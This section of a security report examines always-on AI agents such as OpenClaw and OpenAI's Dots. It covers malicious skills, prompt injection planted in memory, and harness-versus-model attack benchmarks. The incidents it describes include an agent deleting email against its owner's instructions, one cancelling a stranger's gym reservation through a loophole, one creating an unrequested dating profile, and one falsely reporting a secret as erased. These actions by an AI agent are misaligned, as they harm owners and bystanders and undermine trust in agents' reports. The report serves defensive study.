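To deal with tools that change, Anthropic keeps a connector directory under "ongoing review", though its engineers don't say how often reviews take place. They advise treating any connector outside the directory as untrusted and trying it first on fake data. ClawHub accepts skills from almost anyone and publishes its scan results. According to its documentation, the main check takes place when a new version is released.

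Neither kind of review covers everything a tool brings in. A GitHub connector can pass a malware check and still load a file from somebody's project that contains a prompt injection. Claude Code and Cowork therefore send tool calls through a checkpoint that can inspect the results before the model receives them. Anthropic's engineers say this slows the agent down and isn't a perfect defence.

Users of lab-built agents can also install skills from outside any such directory. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes Anthropic's documentation as strongly recommending skills "only from trusted sources", which leaves users to decide which sources to trust. That can be difficult. In an attack that began in July 2026, the attacker published "improved" copies of popular coding-agent skills, and the copies installed a Windows password stealer. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a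 Windows password stealer* describes them as copies of Claude Code skills.

On 26 November, the security firm AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were copies of other repositories, so there are far fewer distinct malicious skills. One was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three independent security audits.

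The harness can also be the compromised package. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog on an attack against the coding agent Cline, in which the developer's authority passed to "an entirely separate agent" that the developer had never evaluated. This account is second-hand, but it describes a risk that checking skills can't remove, because the developer had chosen to trust Cline itself.

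## Running unattended: schedules, memory and actions nobody asked for

In the dentist example, the deployer sends a message and the agent runs one errand. Many owners also want the agent to work when they haven't sent a message, say by checking the mail at seven every morning and dealing with any appointments it finds. Nobody is then around to notice if the agent picks the wrong day or follows an instruction hidden in an email.

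### What starts a run when nobody is there

A language model does nothing between calls, so the harness has to start every run. OpenClaw uses its gateway for this, since the gateway is always on anyway, and Hermes Agent uses its background process.

The simplest trigger is a scheduled job, which is an instruction saved to run on a single date, at an interval, or in a repeating pattern such as every weekday at seven. The gateway keeps the job on disk, so the job survives a restart. At the set time, the gateway hands the instruction to the agent much as it would a new message. The agent can also create jobs with a scheduling tool, which is how it handles requests like "remind me on Friday". The same tool lets one run set up later runs that the owner never asked for.

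OpenClaw calls its other trigger a heartbeat. In early 2026, the gateway by default ran the agent every 30 minutes with an instruction to read a short checklist file. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed phrase, which the harness discarded so that the owner got no message. That is 48 runs a day, or about 17,500 a year, and the owner hears about very few of them. Each run also sends some context to the model provider, usually at the owner's expense.

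A heartbeat leaves the model more to decide than a scheduled job does. "Every Monday, send me the week's appointments" is a fairly definite task, but "see whether anything needs attention" requires the model to judge what matters. OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt included an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. This is a sensible precaution, but the model may not follow it because it is only text in the context.

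Permission prompts are poorly suited to unattended jobs. If a job needs approval at three in the morning, OpenClaw falls back to refusing, and the job fails. An owner who wakes up to a failed job several days in a row has a good reason to loosen the policy. OpenClaw's default for commands has no prompt, so the problem doesn't arise there. Companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI justifies its automatic reviewer partly on the grounds that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask whether it may contact a website.

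In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop. An owner who is chatting with the agent at least sees its replies and may notice something odd. During a scheduled run, the owner has no such chance until they next look at their phone.

### How a planted instruction lasts

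Without memory, an agent would start every scheduled run from nothing and have to ask again which dentist its owner uses. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* attributes much of the program's appeal to its ability to remember interactions from weeks or months ago. OpenClaw's memory began as ordinary text files, some for lasting facts and some for daily notes. The agent writes most of the notes, and later sessions load or search them.

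An ordinary prompt injection can do harm only while its text is in the context, but memory can make it last much longer. An agent might read a message with a hidden instruction and, instead of acting on it, save it as a note about the owner's preferences. The note may not record that it came from a stranger. When a later run loads it alongside the owner's real preferences, little distinguishes it from them. By then the owner may have deleted the original message, and the later run might have the tools to act on the instruction even if the first run didn't.

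Oso's *The Clawbot/Moltbot/Openclaw Problem* compares this to slipping a goal into the agent's task list, where a bad input today can take effect next week. Oso sells access-control software and gives a general argument, not a documented attack. The argument is still sound because it assumes only that agents read text from strangers and save notes, and OpenClaw agents routinely do both.

The delay makes the cause harder to find. An investigator needs to know when the agent wrote the note, which may have been weeks earlier in a different conversation, and what it had just read.

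The most reliable defence is to limit what a run can do with a bad note. A job that only compiles a list of appointments doesn't need the mail-sending tool. It can also start in a fresh session without long-term memory, although it then won't have access to saved preferences, such as the owner's dislike of early mornings. Recording the source of every note and asking the owner before saving anything that works as a standing instruction would also help. The owner can also read the memory files now and then, which is tedious but takes no expertise.

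### The inbox that an agent started to delete

Agents also do damage when they forget instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an OpenClaw agent started deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. It had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox.

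Yue's real inbox was much larger, and reading it filled the model's context. When that happens, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Yue says compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb".

Yue's agent held a token that allowed it to delete any of her email, but she intended it to delete nothing without her approval. The only restriction was a sentence in the conversation, which the harness could drop when it compacted the conversation into a summary. If she had given the agent a mail tool that couldn't delete, or put an approval rule in the harness, compaction wouldn't have removed the restriction.

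The diagnosis is her own, and she called the episode a rookie mistake. But she had taken a reasonable precaution by trying the agent on a test inbox first, as most security advice recommends. That inbox was too small to trigger the step that failed.

### The dating profile

Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents represent their owners, and was screening possible matches. Luo said in press interviews that he hadn't explicitly told it to do this and that the profile didn't reflect who he really was.

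The agent less clearly exceeded its instructions here. Luo had told it to explore platforms for agents, and MoltMatch was one, so his permission literally covered it. But he intended an experiment with software and presumably didn't expect to become part of it. A person given the same errand would have known to ask first, because a dating profile makes claims to strangers about someone's private life.

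The agent's actions also affected the strangers it screened, who had reason to think that Luo was looking for a match, or at least that he knew about the profile. The news agency AFP found another MoltMatch profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent, though a person could have made that one as easily as an agent.

### The gym waiting list

The most serious of these incidents began with an ordinary request. An Australian man whom ABC News calls Andrew found booking his morning gym classes a chore, so he asked his OpenClaw agent to do it. The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead.

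Andrew then brought up the waiting list for a full class. The agent found that the gym's booking system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it. Willison (2026), who identifies the model as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, quotes the agent as writing that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and reports its claim that the cancellation had gone through. Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, and it replied that it couldn't add the other customer back.

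Reports differ on what Andrew asked for. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reports that he asked *whether* the agent could move him up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to do so. If the first version is right, Andrew asked a question, and the agent answered it by trying the method on a real person. Even in the second version, he permitted the agent to use his gym account and improve his place in the queue, but surely only by means the gym allows its members.

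Andrew was in the chat throughout, so this wasn't strictly an unattended run. But he saw only the agent's messages, and the one about the cancellation arrived after it had happened. Having a user present doesn't help much if the harness doesn't stop to let them respond. A sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because the agent needed access to the gym's website to do its job. A permission prompt might have worked if its text had made clear that the agent was about to cancel someone else's place.

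In a notice published the day after the ABC story, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), classed the gym incident as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. The term fits that case well but not the other two. Yue's agent lost an instruction that was already clear. Luo's agent had a very broad instruction, and clearer wording might have helped.

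The gym's software was also at fault. A booking system should not let one customer cancel another's reservation, whether a person or an agent sends the request. ASD advises online services to expect agents to find such flaws quickly. It advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review actions that involve other people or outside services. The advice on review is more useful, because most people would have considered booking a gym class low-risk.

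### How OpenAI controls agents that keep running

OpenAI has to solve the same problem for its own staff, who can't watch every agent they start. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the controls its security teams want for Codex. These controls set what an agent can access, which systems it may interact with and when a person must approve an action. They also keep records for explaining the agent's behaviour afterwards.

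That account is about coding agents. An agent like OpenClaw, which runs for months and writes to people outside the company, needs the same controls plus two more.

One safeguard is a trusted control service, a separate program that holds the schedule, approval rules, keys and off switch where the agent can't change them. OpenClaw's gateway does these jobs, but on a default installation the agent can reach the gateway's files. The flaw that let an agent loosen its own sandbox settings shows why the separation matters. If the control service ran on another machine, a confused or manipulated agent could still do its current task badly, but it couldn't schedule future tasks for itself.

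The other is an identity for the agent. If it has its own email address and accounts, the dentist's receptionist can tell who wrote, the logs separate its actions from the owner's, and the owner can revoke its access without changing their own passwords. The 1Password customer with the separate Mac mini already had most of this. OpenAI's consumer agents will soon have their own email addresses too, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

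### Dots

Those agents, called Dots, work between chats much as an OpenClaw agent does. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching the internet bill for a price rise. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects.

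OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises an assistant that finds ways to help "before you ask". In one example, a Dot notices, unprompted, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy, but waits for the user's approval before contacting the shop to request a refund. Yue wanted the same arrangement for her inbox.

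Some of these limits apply to particular kinds of action. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) collects most of them from OpenAI's help pages:

| Action | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Open a website the Dot hasn't used before | Approve it, if the setting is "Always ask" |
| Sign in with a saved login | Approve it once, after which the Dot stays signed in until the session expires |
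| Make a payment or a booking | Approve it; OpenAI's wording is that the Dot is designed to ask |
| Change a password or transfer money | Take over and do it personally |

In the United States, a Dot can also buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves the purchase, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

"Designed to ask" could mean that code always stops the Dot, or that the Dot is trained to stop and usually does. Yue's experience shows why the difference matters. The single approval for a sign-in is also weaker than it looks, because a login the user approves on Monday may still work for a run on Thursday night. In its article on OpenClaw, 1Password, one of the password managers that Dots can use, criticised the industry for treating agents like ordinary apps, with a consent screen and a one-time approval.

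Email isn't in the table, but a Dot with access to a mailbox can send messages, and whether it asks first seems to depend on what the user has allowed. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a Dot may do by itself and can add Custom Rules, and that a separate check runs before it acts. OpenAI also concedes that its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

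### The gap that remains

People who want an agent that works overnight can now use a Dot instead of installing OpenClaw, but the two have different defaults. Each Dot has its own computer, with a browser that runs on OpenAI's machines, so a mistake can affect the accounts the user has connected but not the files on their laptop. An OpenClaw agent with default settings can reach both, and nothing in those settings makes it ask before it pays for something. A user can also pause a Dot from its profile, which presumably doesn't depend on the agent reading and obeying a message.

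Only one of the three incidents clearly falls under the confirmations that OpenAI describes for Dots. With "Always ask" on, Luo would have had to approve the visit to MoltMatch. Andrew would have had to approve his own bookings, but cancelling a stranger's place is neither a payment nor a booking. Deleting email isn't on the list either. In those two cases, the user would have depended on a Custom Rule, the separate check or the model's own judgement.

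OpenClaw, however, has the advantage on memory. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify" individual memories, according to the help pages that Xcelcor quotes. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but leaves what the Dot already has. A user who suspects that a Dot has saved a planted instruction can't look for it and may have to delete the whole Dot to be sure it is gone. An OpenClaw owner whose agent keeps its memory in text files can open the files and delete the instruction.

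OpenClaw's owners can close much of the gap themselves, mostly with existing controls. An owner can create a second agent for scheduled jobs, let it read mail and the calendar, and deny it the tools that run commands, delete things or write to other people. For the dentist booking, that agent would find the reminder at seven, pick a free morning and leave a draft for the owner to send. The drawback is that someone else may take the appointment before the owner wakes up and sends the draft.

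## How much protection comes from the model and how much from the framework

A deployer who runs Claude in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code keeps the same model but changes the harness, the program around it. Suppose the dentist's reminder contains a prompt injection. The model may ignore it, or the harness may block the injected action. If the model provides nearly all of the protection, a deployer with a good model is about as safe in OpenClaw as in a lab-built agent, but if the harness provides much of it, a model's safety record in one program won't apply to the other.

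### What a comparison has to hold fixed

To measure how much protection the framework provides, researchers have to run the same model in two frameworks and keep everything else the same, including the exact model version, attacks, tools, accounts and permissions. An agent without a mail tool, for example, can't leak mail whichever model it uses. Researchers also have to check that the agent still does its job, because one that crashes before opening a malicious email could be wrongly counted as having resisted the attack.

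The choice of attacks can also bias the result. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tested coding agents on projects with planted malicious instructions and found that an attack developed against one agent works far less often on another. If researchers develop their attacks on OpenClaw, other harnesses will tend to look safer than they are.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest tests, screened its cases by running them in OpenClaw, then tried 330 of them on seven harnesses with four leading models. More than half of the attacks succeeded against most combinations of harness and model, and the remaining combinations were much less useful as agents. Leading models are clearly still vulnerable, but the paper selected these attacks partly because they work, so the success rate doesn't predict how often an ordinary owner's agent will fail.

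### One model in several harnesses

The most direct answer comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*. They wrote 328 cases in which a malicious instruction gets into something the agent keeps, such as its memory or a skill, and takes effect later during a harmless request. Several of their runs share a model or a harness:

| Harness | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
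| Codex | GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.96% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6-Sol | 5.20% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.93% |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 8.91% |
| Hermes Agent | Kimi K3 | 10.81% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.27% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.84% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.70% |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.6 | 53.37% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M2.5 | 54.26% |

OpenClaw did slightly worse than Codex with the same OpenAI model, and Hermes Agent did slightly worse than Kimi Code, which comes from the company that trains Kimi. These gaps are too small to mean much. The gap between Codex and OpenClaw is about four cases in 328, each case ran only once, and OpenClaw, Kimi Code and Hermes Agent couldn't run every case.

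The third row is more surprising because GPT-5.6-Sol failed more than four times as often in Claude Code as in Codex, and about three times as often as in OpenClaw. So a lab-built harness isn't necessarily safer than a community-built one. One possible reason is that other companies' models handle Claude Code's prompts and tools less well because Anthropic writes them for Claude, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

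Changing the model inside Claude Code moved the success rate from about 1% to 54%, a much wider range than any change of harness produced. Zhang and colleagues still consider the two effects similar in size because they prefer a 0-to-100 score that gives more credit for stopping an attack early. Changing the harness shifted that score by 22.9 points, and changing the model shifted it by 36. They conclude that the pairing of model and harness "is the smallest unit that carries a meaningful safety claim".

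These runs used each harness's most permissive unattended mode, so Claude Code ran without its permission prompts. The comparison therefore mostly reflects how each harness stores text and presents it to the model. It doesn't measure how much protection a careful owner would get from approvals and a sandbox. The runs used OpenClaw 2026.7.1, which came out before version 2.0.

Results from other tests differ on which harness is safest. *Trojan Horse* found that changing the model within one harness changed the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, more than changing the harness did, and advises developers to choose the model first. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), attacks hidden in code projects succeeded more often against Codex than against the community harness OpenCode, although both ran GPT-5.4. Claude Code resisted the attacks best, but it ran only Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its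 resistance could have come from either the model or the harness.

*AgentHazard* (2026) points the other way. It ran an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in both OpenClaw and Claude Code and divided each harmful task into steps. Attack success rates were close after the first step, at 30% in OpenClaw and 34% in Claude Code, but over the whole task they were 64% and 43%. Few owners would choose such a weak model today, but the result suggests that a harness can make a large difference when the model offers little protection.

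### OpenClaw and five commercial versions

Several Chinese companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (April 2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five of these versions on 205 cases in 13 categories. The categories follow the usual course of a break-in, from gathering information about a system to stealing credentials, sending data out and destroying files.

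| Framework | Company behind the version | Attacks that succeeded, of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 33 (16.1%) |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | None | 40 (19.5%) |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | None | 50 (24.4%) |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 61 (29.8%) |
| KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 84 (41.0%) |
| AutoClaw with GLM-4.6V | Zhipu AI | 102 (49.8%) |
| QClaw | Tencent | 113 (55.1%) |

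The agents complied most often with requests to gather information, where attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. Many of those requests are things an owner might reasonably ask for, such as a summary of the computer's network settings, so some of the "successful attacks" are ordinary tasks. Of the 162 cases outside the two information-gathering categories, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini failed 14 (9%) and QClaw failed 75 (46%). QClaw was especially weak at protecting credentials, where 12 of 14 attacks succeeded, and at stopping data from being sent out, where 12 of 15 did. It resisted most attempts to cause outright damage.

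The design only partly separates the effect of the model from that of the framework. Changing the model within OpenClaw raised the total from 40 to 50, while switching from OpenClaw to KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 raised it from 50 to 84, so the framework mattered more in these two comparisons. But KimiClaw is itself a layer on top of OpenClaw, usually hosted in Moonshot's cloud, so the difference may come from the machine, the tools or the settings as much as from any new code. The results also didn't all move in the same direction, since three of 15 attempts to send data out succeeded in OpenClaw and none did in KimiClaw.

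QClaw's 55.1% is the hardest figure to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute its results to Claude Sonnet 4 in one passage, but elsewhere they describe QClaw as built around Kimi 2.5, with DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen as alternatives. Without knowing which model was tested, nobody can tell whether Tencent's changes made OpenClaw less safe. OpenClaw's 19.5% was measured with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, so it is weak evidence of how OpenClaw performs with a leading one.

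### What approval checks added

Researchers can also test the same harness with and without a protection. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) did this in March 2026 for *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, using 47 hostile scenarios and six models. They ran each scenario first in unmodified OpenClaw, then with an added layer that inspects every tool call. The layer allows familiar harmless commands, looks for signs of known attacks, and holds anything of medium risk or above until a person approves it.

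| Model in OpenClaw | Scenarios blocked before, of 47 | Scenarios blocked after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83.0%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68.1%) | 34 (72.3%) |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 (48.9%) | 31 (66.0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (27.7%) | 15 (31.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23.4%) | 12 (25.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17.0%) | 9 (19.1%) |

Switching from the weakest model to the strongest blocked 31 more scenarios, while adding the approval layer blocked at most eight more. The layer did not necessarily help more when the model let more attacks through. DeepSeek let 39 through, and the layer caught only one of them.

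This is because the layer asks for approval only when it recognises a danger. It judges each tool call separately, so it can miss an attack that disguises its commands or spreads them over several harmless-looking steps. A harness that asked before every command would have given a person the chance to refuse all 39, but it would also have caused the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw. Shan and colleagues leave testing the approval step with real people to future work, so their results show how well the layer notices attacks, not how well people judge them.

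The "after" column adds the layer's new blocks to the first run's total, so it could not fall below that total, even if a model accepted a request in the second run that it had refused in the first.

The study also calls OpenClaw an architecture without built-in security constraints, which goes too far. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examined the code as it stood in February and reports permitted-sender lists, device pairing and a container sandbox, though the sandbox was off for the owner's main session. The "sandbox" in the March tests was an ordinary folder, and the first run recorded attempts to leave it without blocking them. The low scores for sandbox escapes, 17% blocked on average, therefore show that models seldom recognise the edge of a folder as a limit, and are not evidence that OpenClaw's container fails.

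### Agents of Chaos

Tests with prepared scenarios miss much of what happens when an agent deals with real people for days. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord, where its owner and other people could write to it.

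The study describes eleven cases that revealed problems. In one, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. A third tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its own mail setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the mail program.

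The agents also refused improper requests in several cases. One rejected more than 14 variations on a fake claim of authority. Others refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored messages. But an agent's caution could change within a day or two, depending on how somebody phrased the request. One recognised an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, for instance, but the same trick worked in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt.

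Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the program in "sudo mode" (with administrator rights), with guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, then presented the results as what users get out of the box. He acknowledged that the researchers later added a short note about the guardrails to the paper, but complained that the headlines didn't change. The paper now explains that the agents had unrestricted command access, and in some cases administrator rights, "in contrast to the default settings". It also acknowledges that the set-up ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting people who don't trust each other share an agent.

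He is right that the study doesn't measure the risk to one owner who keeps the agent private. The complaint about sandboxing is weaker. Each agent had its own machine, which is more separation than most owners provide. OpenClaw's current defaults also leave its sandbox off and let commands run without asking for approval. More importantly, the email leaks didn't depend on administrator rights. They happened because the agent had a mailbox and a channel where other people could write to it, and a sandbox removes neither.

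The study is therefore good evidence that owners couldn't rely on either model to protect them from other people in the channel. That supports Steinberger's rule of one trusted person per agent and is a warning to teams that break it. The study gives no failure rates, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find problems and didn't record every failed attempt. It also doesn't rank the two models, because the researchers didn't put the same requests to all six agents. OpenClaw has changed a great deal since February, and the agents received an upgrade partway through the study.

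### Anthropic's prompt-injection scores

Model providers publish much more reassuring numbers. Anthropic reports that single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases.

Repetition alone could explain the increase. If each attempt succeeds 0.06% of the time, which rounds to 0.1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 6% of the time. For an agent that reads its owner's email all day, the success rate over 100 attempts is more useful than the rate for one, since a stranger can send 100 emails almost for free.

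Neither figure can be applied directly to OpenClaw, or even to other tests of the same model. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 2.84% for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, nearly thirty times the single-attempt rate, when instructions reached the model through memory, skills and similar routes. In Anthropic's February exercise, the malicious text came from the user and Claude obeyed it almost every time, though the exercise may have used a different Claude model.

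Much of the protection depends on the harness, which controls what outside text enters the context and how it is labeled. Li and colleagues point out that agents like OpenClaw may load memory and instruction files into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), where a model is more likely to treat a planted sentence as authoritative. An owner who connects OpenClaw to Claude with an API key also gets the model without Claude Code's checkpoint for tool results.

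The harness also affects how much harm a successful injection can do. An injection that succeeds against an agent with read-only access to a calendar may reveal some appointments. If the agent can run any command, the same injection could expose every file its owner has. A 0.1% success rate may be acceptable for the first agent and far too high for the second.

A newer or larger model isn't always more resistant to attacks. In the August tests, Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash let 13.41% of attacks through in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness. Models released since Opus 4.7 may well score better on the same benchmark.

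### Attacks the model doesn't get to judge

Some attacks barely involve the model's judgement. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) installed malicious skills in OpenClaw and tested them with four models. When the skill was only text, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time with Claude Opus. When the skill included a script, the attack succeeded at least 77% of the time with every model. Once the agent starts a script, the computer runs it without further input from the model, so even a model with excellent prompt-injection scores offers little protection. The sandbox and the tool policy have to limit what the script can do.

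Commercial harnesses don't always provide those limits either. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two proprietary agent products, an assistant for fixing software bugs and a platform for building chatbots. They ran their own commands on the servers behind both products and found that both agents' containers were poorly isolated. On the chatbot platform, the model identified code as potentially unsafe and then ran it anyway. The bug-fixing assistant's developers had relied partly on user approval, but an attacker could give the agent instructions that were hidden from the person approving the task.

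These tools were not Claude Code or Codex, and their makers have had time to fix them, but they show that a company's formal review process can't replace a working boundary. According to the same researchers, OpenClaw has the opposite problem. It offers many controls, but they apply at several levels, and complicated rules determine which one takes precedence. An owner can write a policy that passes the security audit but doesn't do what they meant, because the audit can check only the settings.

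## How flaws are reported, audited and fixed

Several of the failures in earlier sections were coding mistakes in protections that owners had good reason to trust. When someone finds such a mistake, the usual practice is to tell the developers privately so they can release a corrected version. OpenClaw owners then have to install it.

### From a private report to a new version

One flaw in OpenClaw could expose stored credentials when an owner connected the agent to an online account. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, reported it on 25 February and published an advisory on 30 March, by which time OpenClaw had released an update. Keeping the report private until then meant that attackers couldn't learn about the flaw from it before owners could fix it.

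Researchers can file a private report with the project on GitHub or send an email. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks for the version they tested, a way to reproduce the problem, proof of harm and a suggested repair. The maintainers check whether the flaw is real, rate its severity and write a patch. They then publish an advisory that lists the affected versions.

Many advisories also get a CVE number, sometimes from an outside company. For example, the security firm VulnCheck assigned *CVE-2026-41377* (GCVE, 2026) to a flaw that let owners install a plug-in even though its security scan had failed. Version 2026.3.31 fixed the flaw.

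OpenClaw's trust page sets a target for each step:

| Severity | First response | Decision on the report | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 hours | 48 hours | 7 days |
| High | 48 hours | 5 days | 30 days |
| Medium | 5 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Low | 14 days | 30 days | Best effort |

These are ambitious targets for a team whose members mostly have other jobs. The trust page lists Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who found the open gateways in January, as responsible for the process. It also says the project will consider paying for serious findings, but the security policy rules out paid reports because the project has no budget for them.

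### 1,309 reports in 111 days

Steinberger published the project's totals for 10 January to 30 April 2026 on OpenClaw's blog. The last column and the percentages follow from his figures:

| Outcome | All reports | Labelled critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |
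| Total | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |

That is almost twelve reports a day. Steinberger writes that a security advisory used to mean stopping all other work, which was annoying when it happened five times a year but impossible at fifteen times a day.

He also concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. The table supports this, but changes to the ratings may explain part of the difference. When maintainers accept an exaggerated report, they can lower its rating before publishing it, which takes it out of the critical column. They have little reason to correct the rating of a report they are about to close. The 87% is therefore probably higher than the share of alarming reports that turned out to be wrong.

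"Invalid" can also cover several kinds of report. Steinberger's examples are reports that an agent designed to run commands can do so, or that someone who already has the gateway token can do harm with it. The security policy also lets maintainers close later reports of a flaw they already know about. If they count those as invalid, some of the 746 reports described real flaws that someone else had reported first.

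### What counts as a flaw

OpenClaw's maintainers sort reports using a written trust model, which lists what the software is meant to protect and from whom. A valid report must show someone getting past one of those protections, such as the login, the tool policy or the sandbox.

Suppose a hidden instruction in the dentist's email leads an agent to run a command. Under OpenClaw's default settings, the maintainers would close a report of this, because those settings allow the agent to run any command. If the owner had denied the agent the command tool and it ran the command anyway, the report would describe a flaw, even if the email and the damage were the same.

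OpenClaw's earlier policy had three exclusions: exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection. A later version has ten, including complaints about settings with "dangerously" in their names and reports of attacks that require access to the owner's files. But it narrows the exclusion for prompt injection, which no longer applies if the injection gets past another protection.

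The trust model sometimes helps the person reporting a flaw, as it did with the guard on the gateway's settings. In OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the maintainers rated one gap in that guard as medium severity because it didn't let a stranger break into the gateway. They fixed it by making the guard block more settings.

In May, the maintainers published OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) about a further gap in the guard. They rated it high because the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard separates it from the owner. This time, they made the guard refuse any change it doesn't specifically permit. This is a better repair because they no longer have to anticipate every dangerous setting.

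Reporters have learned to argue in the same terms. In a report that GitLab reproduces, the researcher who described the flaw that let message writers edit the approved-sender list pointed out that similar commands already required administrator rights. The researcher was therefore reporting the missing check as a bug in an existing protection rather than asking for a new one.

### Is the trust model fair?

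Steinberger says in his defence that OpenClaw receives many reports that mistake intended behaviour for flaws, often from people using AI tools that misinterpret the project. Other projects have had the same trouble. In January, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after a flood of plausible but worthless reports.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* supports this defence. The security firm, which later audited OpenClaw, found that without guidance, AI models rate everything as critical. A written threat model and clear severity rules were among the best remedies, and one cryptography project's documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms. Trail of Bits also quotes a maintainer who says other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our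 project".

One objection to how OpenClaw handles reports is that its maintainers set the rules for judging them. They decided that agents may run commands without approval by default, so a report that this default is dangerous is invalid under those rules. Under OpenClaw's current trust model, a report that an agent can read other people's sessions is also invalid, even though OpenClaw encourages teams to share a gateway in version 2.0. Closed reports normally stay private, so outsiders can't check how the maintainers judged the 746 reports.

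The rules also affect research that uses the published advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April. Of these, 11 (2.3%) concerned the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. If maintainers close most reports of prompt injection, this number will be low even if the risk to owners is high.

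OpenClaw's own pages are also inconsistent about what it promises. The trust page says that "nothing is out of scope", although this seems to mean that it covers all of the project's programs and services. More seriously, the same page says commands need approval by default unless they are on the owner's list, while the current documentation says approval isn't required by default. A researcher who relied on the trust page could report the actual default as a flaw and have the report closed.

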